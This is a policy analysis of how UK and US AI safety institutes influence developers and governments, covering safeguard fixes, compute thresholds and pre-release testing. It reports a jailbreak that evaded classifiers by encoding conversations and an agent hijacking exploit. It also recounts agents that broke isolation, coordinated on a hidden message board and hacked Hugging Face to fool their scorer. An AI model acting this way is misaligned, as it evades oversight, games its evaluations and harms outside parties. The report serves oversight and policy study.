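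Members of Parliament have been more critical. In May 2026 a minister told the Commons that the Institute had helped put Britain at the international frontier of thinking about AI policy. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, replied that its pre-release tests had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. This is a fair criticism of a system that relies on voluntary testing, but a weaker one of the Institute's research, because an institute can find a problem and still have no power to stop a company from releasing the model.

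In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked what companies had to report after such incidents and how confident the government was in developers' tests. She requested an answer by 18 September. In March, before OpenAI's incident and the Institute's own, Narayan had told Parliament that close collaboration with industry allowed the government and developers to share information about risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

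Taylor (2026), a journalist, also asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew, and described it as "treading a delicate path". These questions are mainly about the institute's powers. To assess its research, Parliament could ask for a review more like the 2023 review of the Turing Institute, with biologists, security specialists and social scientists who can see the unpublished tests and have no stake in the results.

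## Whether governments and AI developers use the results

AI developers have repaired their safeguards because government testers broke them, and the records support this fairly well. The link to research is much weaker for bigger decisions, such as which models a law covers. Research seems to have given officials ideas, but events and politics often determined how officials used them.

### Changing decisions, changing minds and supplying support

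In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), Carol Weiss drew on long experience with the US government to describe seven ways officials use social science. The three that matter most for AI are changing a decision, changing how people think about a problem, and supporting a decision already made.

Weiss thought research rarely changed decisions directly, and that the decisions it did change were usually small. For research to have this effect, someone with authority has to face a well-defined choice that depends partly on information. The findings also have to be clear, arrive in time and not offend any strong political interest.

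More often, concepts from research spread slowly among officials and the public, a process Weiss called enlightenment. The AI Security Institute wants its trends report to work this way, by giving governments, industry and the public a shared understanding of AI. Conaway, who has worked on linking research and policy, also thinks this use is far more common than direct use, but harder to see. But Weiss warned that wrong ideas can spread in the same way, and that sensational research gets more attention.

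Politicians who have already taken a side use research to argue for it. An agency may also fund or associate with well-known researchers to gain prestige or deflect criticism, regardless of what those researchers find.

Each use needs different evidence. Suppose an institute publishes a study of chatbot fraud, and soon afterwards a ministry requires chatbot companies to test for it. If the ministry's drafts from before the study mention no such test and its later drafts copy the study's design, the study probably changed the decision. If the minister had promised the test a month before the study came out, the study only supported the decision. Now suppose the ministry makes no new rule, but officials who used to blame gullible victims start asking how chatbots gain people's trust. The study may have changed their thinking, but showing that would take meeting minutes or interviews from before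 and after it came out. Changes in decisions or thinking count as uptake, but support for a settled decision doesn't.

There is little systematic evidence on how officials use AI research. In a field experiment published as *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed material on AI policy to more than 7,300 US state legislators. Legislators engaged with stories about as much as with expert information. That is discouraging for institutes that rely on the quality of their evidence, though opening a link doesn't show that a legislator's vote changed. Citations in policy documents are also an unreliable measure of use, because officials can cite papers they haven't read and use papers without citing them.

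### Safeguards that developers changed

In July 2025 the US institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. They combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

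This work passes the removal test. Someone who knew only about AI agents would probably have missed the software flaws, and someone who knew only about ordinary software might have dismissed them as harmless. OpenAI attributes the result to the team's mix of skills.

The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. OpenAI supplied models without some of their guardrails, prototypes, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, how it enforces its rules, and how it trains its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content.

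Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a more fundamental change. Government testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards on many different requests. The jailbreak hid harmful conversations from Anthropic's classifiers by encoding them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks instead of just blocking that method.

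These cases are good evidence that decisions changed, because companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own products. But the documents are less independent than they look. Both companies published their accounts on 12 September 2025, and UK AISI, the British institute, welcomed them the same day. In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, credits CAISI's research with concrete improvements but cites the companies' posts as evidence. Everyone involved had a reason to call the collaboration a success. Data on how often the same attacks succeeded before and after each repair would be more convincing.

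Other people might have found some of these flaws. OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic pays members of the public to report weaknesses. Anthropic thinks this kind of public reporting produces many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler problems. A private firm with the same access could probably have found most of the encoding tricks, because finding them takes more knowledge of AI than of biology. A biologist could judge whether an answer that got past the safeguards was dangerous, but neither company describes a flaw that only a biologist could have found.

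OpenAI also points out that real attackers would not have had the testers' access, so some of the flaws would have been much harder for them to find. It is hard to say how many attacks the repairs prevented.

### Training compute, from papers to laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Engineers estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

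OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. The same year, Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* examined hardware as a way to govern AI. Governments can track chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical and few companies can make them. In July 2023, GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold a law might use. Three governments then used compute in their rules.

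| Rule | Date | Threshold | What it required above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Developers had to report training plans, security measures and test results |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 10²⁶ | Developers must report serious incidents, and the largest must publish safety plans |

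The model with 100 billion parameters would fall just above the EU's threshold and far below the other two.

*Frontier AI Regulation* came out early enough to have influenced Biden's order, and the figures match. But 10²⁶ is also a round number just above what any known model had used by then, so officials could have chosen it independently. The EU's figure is ten times lower, which suggests that research supplied the unit of measurement more than the number. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a much-cited paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, came out in February 2024, after Biden's order and the EU negotiators' deal, so the published paper can't have caused either threshold.

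People may have spread the idea more effectively than papers did. In 2020, Ben Buchanan, a scholar at Georgetown University, described computing power as one of three ingredients of AI that governments could act on, and he was advising the White House on AI when Biden signed the order. The idea could plausibly have reached the order through him, but only drafts or interviews could show whether it did.

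The idea of a compute threshold depended on combining disciplines. Machine learning research showed that compute roughly predicts what a model can do. Lawyers and policy researchers needed a measure that officials could check before a model's release, and compute meets that need because the developer can calculate it before training starts.

The thresholds might well have appeared without any institute, though. In May 2023, two months before GovAI's paper, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing that compute would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence. Companies already measured compute because they paid for it. An institute may have changed how people thought by making the idea more precise and more respectable, but it is harder to argue that the laws depended on its work.

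The US government has since moved away from compute thresholds. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 relies on tests of what a model can do. This may be an improvement if the tests are good, since a compute threshold misses a smaller model that is dangerous because its developer trained it well.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the UK's AI safety institute provided its secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 expert contributors, including some nominated by 30 countries. The second, in February 2026, had more than 100.

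The *International AI Safety Report* summarises evidence and, by design, recommends no policies. It could therefore be very influential even if no specific decision can be traced to it. Weiss's idea of enlightenment best fits this kind of influence.

The Paris summit in February 2025 was the first test of whether governments would use the International AI Safety Report, which they had funded as a common account of AI's risks and which had been published two weeks earlier. The US Vice President, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not about safety. The US and the UK both declined to sign the final declaration. Three days after Vance's speech, the UK renamed its AI institute and narrowed its focus to security, although the report also covered jobs, privacy and bias.

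The EU looks like a better case. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most powerful models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures, and Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, was a vice-chair. But the code's first draft, with its list of systemic risks, dates from November 2024, so the list can't have come from the report's January 2025 edition. The interim version could have influenced it, or the same experts may have given both projects the same advice.

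The 2026 edition had less support in Washington, and Bengio confirmed to *Time* that the US had declined to back it. Still, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, uses the edition's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks to argue that Congress should act. So far, this is use by an advocate rather than a government. The 2025 edition divided risks in a very similar way, so the article doesn't show that the new edition added much.

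Much of the work is multidisciplinary, with different experts covering biology, cyberattacks and employment. A company or a single university department could have reviewed the same literature, perhaps better and faster, but it couldn't have offered a text that experts from 30 countries, including China, had helped to write. The arrangement probably adds legitimacy more than it integrates the disciplines, and that legitimacy is worth less when a government withdraws its support.

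### US access to models before release

Since 2024, CAISI had tested some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The Trump administration was generally hostile to AI oversight until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By early May, officials were considering a system to evaluate advanced models before release. Fortune (2026) attributed the change to concern about Mythos and about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks more broadly.

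CAISI seemed the obvious body to run such a system. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that CAISI was expanding its agreements with developers. On the same day, Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the administration had no authority to require testing but could arrange voluntary tests through CAISI and the government's cybersecurity agency.

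The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary system in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a "covered frontier model" before they release it to other trusted partners. But the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The system's designers must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, among other officials. The order doesn't mention CAISI. A draft from May left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations and allowed up to 90 days' access, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

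The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. That would be real influence, but outsiders can't see whether it has happened. What they could see was CAISI losing ground:

- In June officials told it to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. A letter that Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) released asked the White House to let it publish again.
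- In July its director resigned after about three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. His predecessor had lasted four days.
- In August the White House finished the testing framework but published neither the document nor the tests, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Later that month an NSA official said the agency wanted access to all models, but not which companies were taking part, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported.

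A company's announcement of Mythos did much more to prompt the order than an institute's research did. Mythos would have alarmed officials even if CAISI had never existed. However, CAISI's earlier agreements showed that developers would accept testing, which may have made a voluntary system easier to imagine. Carrying out the order also requires little of what an interdisciplinary institute offers. Testing cyber capabilities takes AI and security specialists, whom the NSA can employ itself, and the order doesn't call for a benchmark of biological or social risks.

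The government's most drastic action that summer bypassed both the order and CAISI. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A jailbreak report from Amazon apparently prompted the controls, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the government relied on verbal evidence and that no expert-led evaluation was reported. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. If these accounts are right, one company's report about a rival had more effect on a release than any published government evaluation.

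An outside institute could help fix a weakness in the new system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on developers for money.

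### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is a useful comparison because it is neither a government body nor a university centre. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

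They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

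Three people told the public more about a major incident than the public learns from most government evaluations of a model. They traced messages and read the agents' reasoning, which AI specialists can do without lawyers or biologists. For this sort of question, a small expert group seems a good substitute for an interdisciplinary institute.

METR openly describes the limits on its independence. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded earlier incidents, a later break-in to OpenAI's systems and the company's planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, then increased the total to about 1,300 after the investigators pointed out gaps.

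The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material because there was too much for anyone to read in the time. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and described malicious behaviour too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied.

OpenAI drew partly on the investigation for its own report. It is unclear whether the investigation led to any changes in safeguards, and METR was not allowed to examine this. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to also study the root causes of such incidents, including whether a developer's fixes would work, and accepts that this could take months.

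### The argument that institutes lend developers credibility

Critics of voluntary testing worry that it makes developers look responsible without restraining them. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Institutes can test unreleased models only with the developers' consent.
2. Institutes can't stop a release, whatever they find.
3. Developers present the tests to the public as a sign of responsibility.
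4. As a result, people trust developers more than they should, or ask for weaker rules.

Evaluators need developers' consent to test their models, and developers can withhold it. Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute when it launched the model in September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It had let the institute test Mythos 5, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports no clear explanation for the change. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests after the institute's accident in July, which may have been a good reason to withhold the model. The need for consent can also influence what evaluators write. METR admits that, while drafting and editing, it considered whether a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, though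 it stands by its conclusions.

Defenders reply that cooperation gets testers much deeper access than a legal demand might. The UK institute saw OpenAI's prototypes and the reasoning of its monitors, and a company complying reluctantly with a law could have handed over much less. Beaumont, the institute's former director, says developers keep coming back because its tests are rigorous.

The institutes also can't block a model. Their defenders can answer that this was never their job. UK AISI describes its purpose as helping governments understand the risks and helping developers improve their security, and leaves the decisions to others. This answer is fair as long as the government has powers and listens to its institute. The US government had powers in June 2026 but seems to have used them without its institute's advice. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that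 the US system for vetting models has little influence over outcomes.

Developers publicise the tests. OpenAI writes that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems", and the Cato Institute notes that when the government restricted Anthropic's models, the company said it had worked with officials to test them. But in their September 2025 posts, the companies also admitted specific and embarrassing flaws, which suggests the posts were more than advertising.

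The claim about public trust has the least support. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reports critics' fears that the June order offers only "performative reassurances", but those fears aren't evidence that anyone felt reassured. An experiment could test the claim by showing people descriptions of the same model with and without a government test and asking how strictly they would regulate it. In Britain, the committee chair who asked in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough was plainly not reassured by them.

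The argument therefore weakens the strongest claims for voluntary testing, but it leaves out the repairs. These make particular attacks harder, so institutes do constrain developers on details, though not on whether or when to release a model.

### The argument that closeness to government narrows research

The opposite worry is that institutes are too close to the state, partly because governments choose what their institutes study. When the UK renamed its institute in 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it will concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

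All funders choose subjects, so this proves little unless governments choose badly. Critics can point to the US centre's official tasks, which include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. That task would make it awkward for the centre to publish evidence that a foreign rule was sensible. The individual models named in NIST's list of the centre's recent work, such as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, are Chinese. The centre's assessments of them may be accurate, but they would be of little use to an American hospital choosing between American models.

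The best reply is that government institutes should do the work that others can't. They have access to intelligence about attackers and can handle dangerous information about weapons, whereas a university can study biased hiring software without a security clearance. The UK institute's agenda is also broader than its name suggests, and includes work on political persuasion and emotional dependence.

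The narrowing would do lasting harm only if other researchers could not fill the gap. On bias they mostly can, because AI ethics has its own conferences and many models are open to anyone. But they can't do this before a model's release, when problems are easiest to fix. Suppose a new safety filter wrongly blocks questions written in African American English. A government team testing the unreleased model for weapons risks could check for this in an afternoon, but may not have been instructed to. University researchers would find it months later, after the filter had blocked questions from many people.

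Governments can also limit what the public learns without changing what an institute studies, as CAISI's experience in June 2026 suggests. The most useful protection would be a rule, agreed before anyone knows the results, about which findings a government institute can publish and when.
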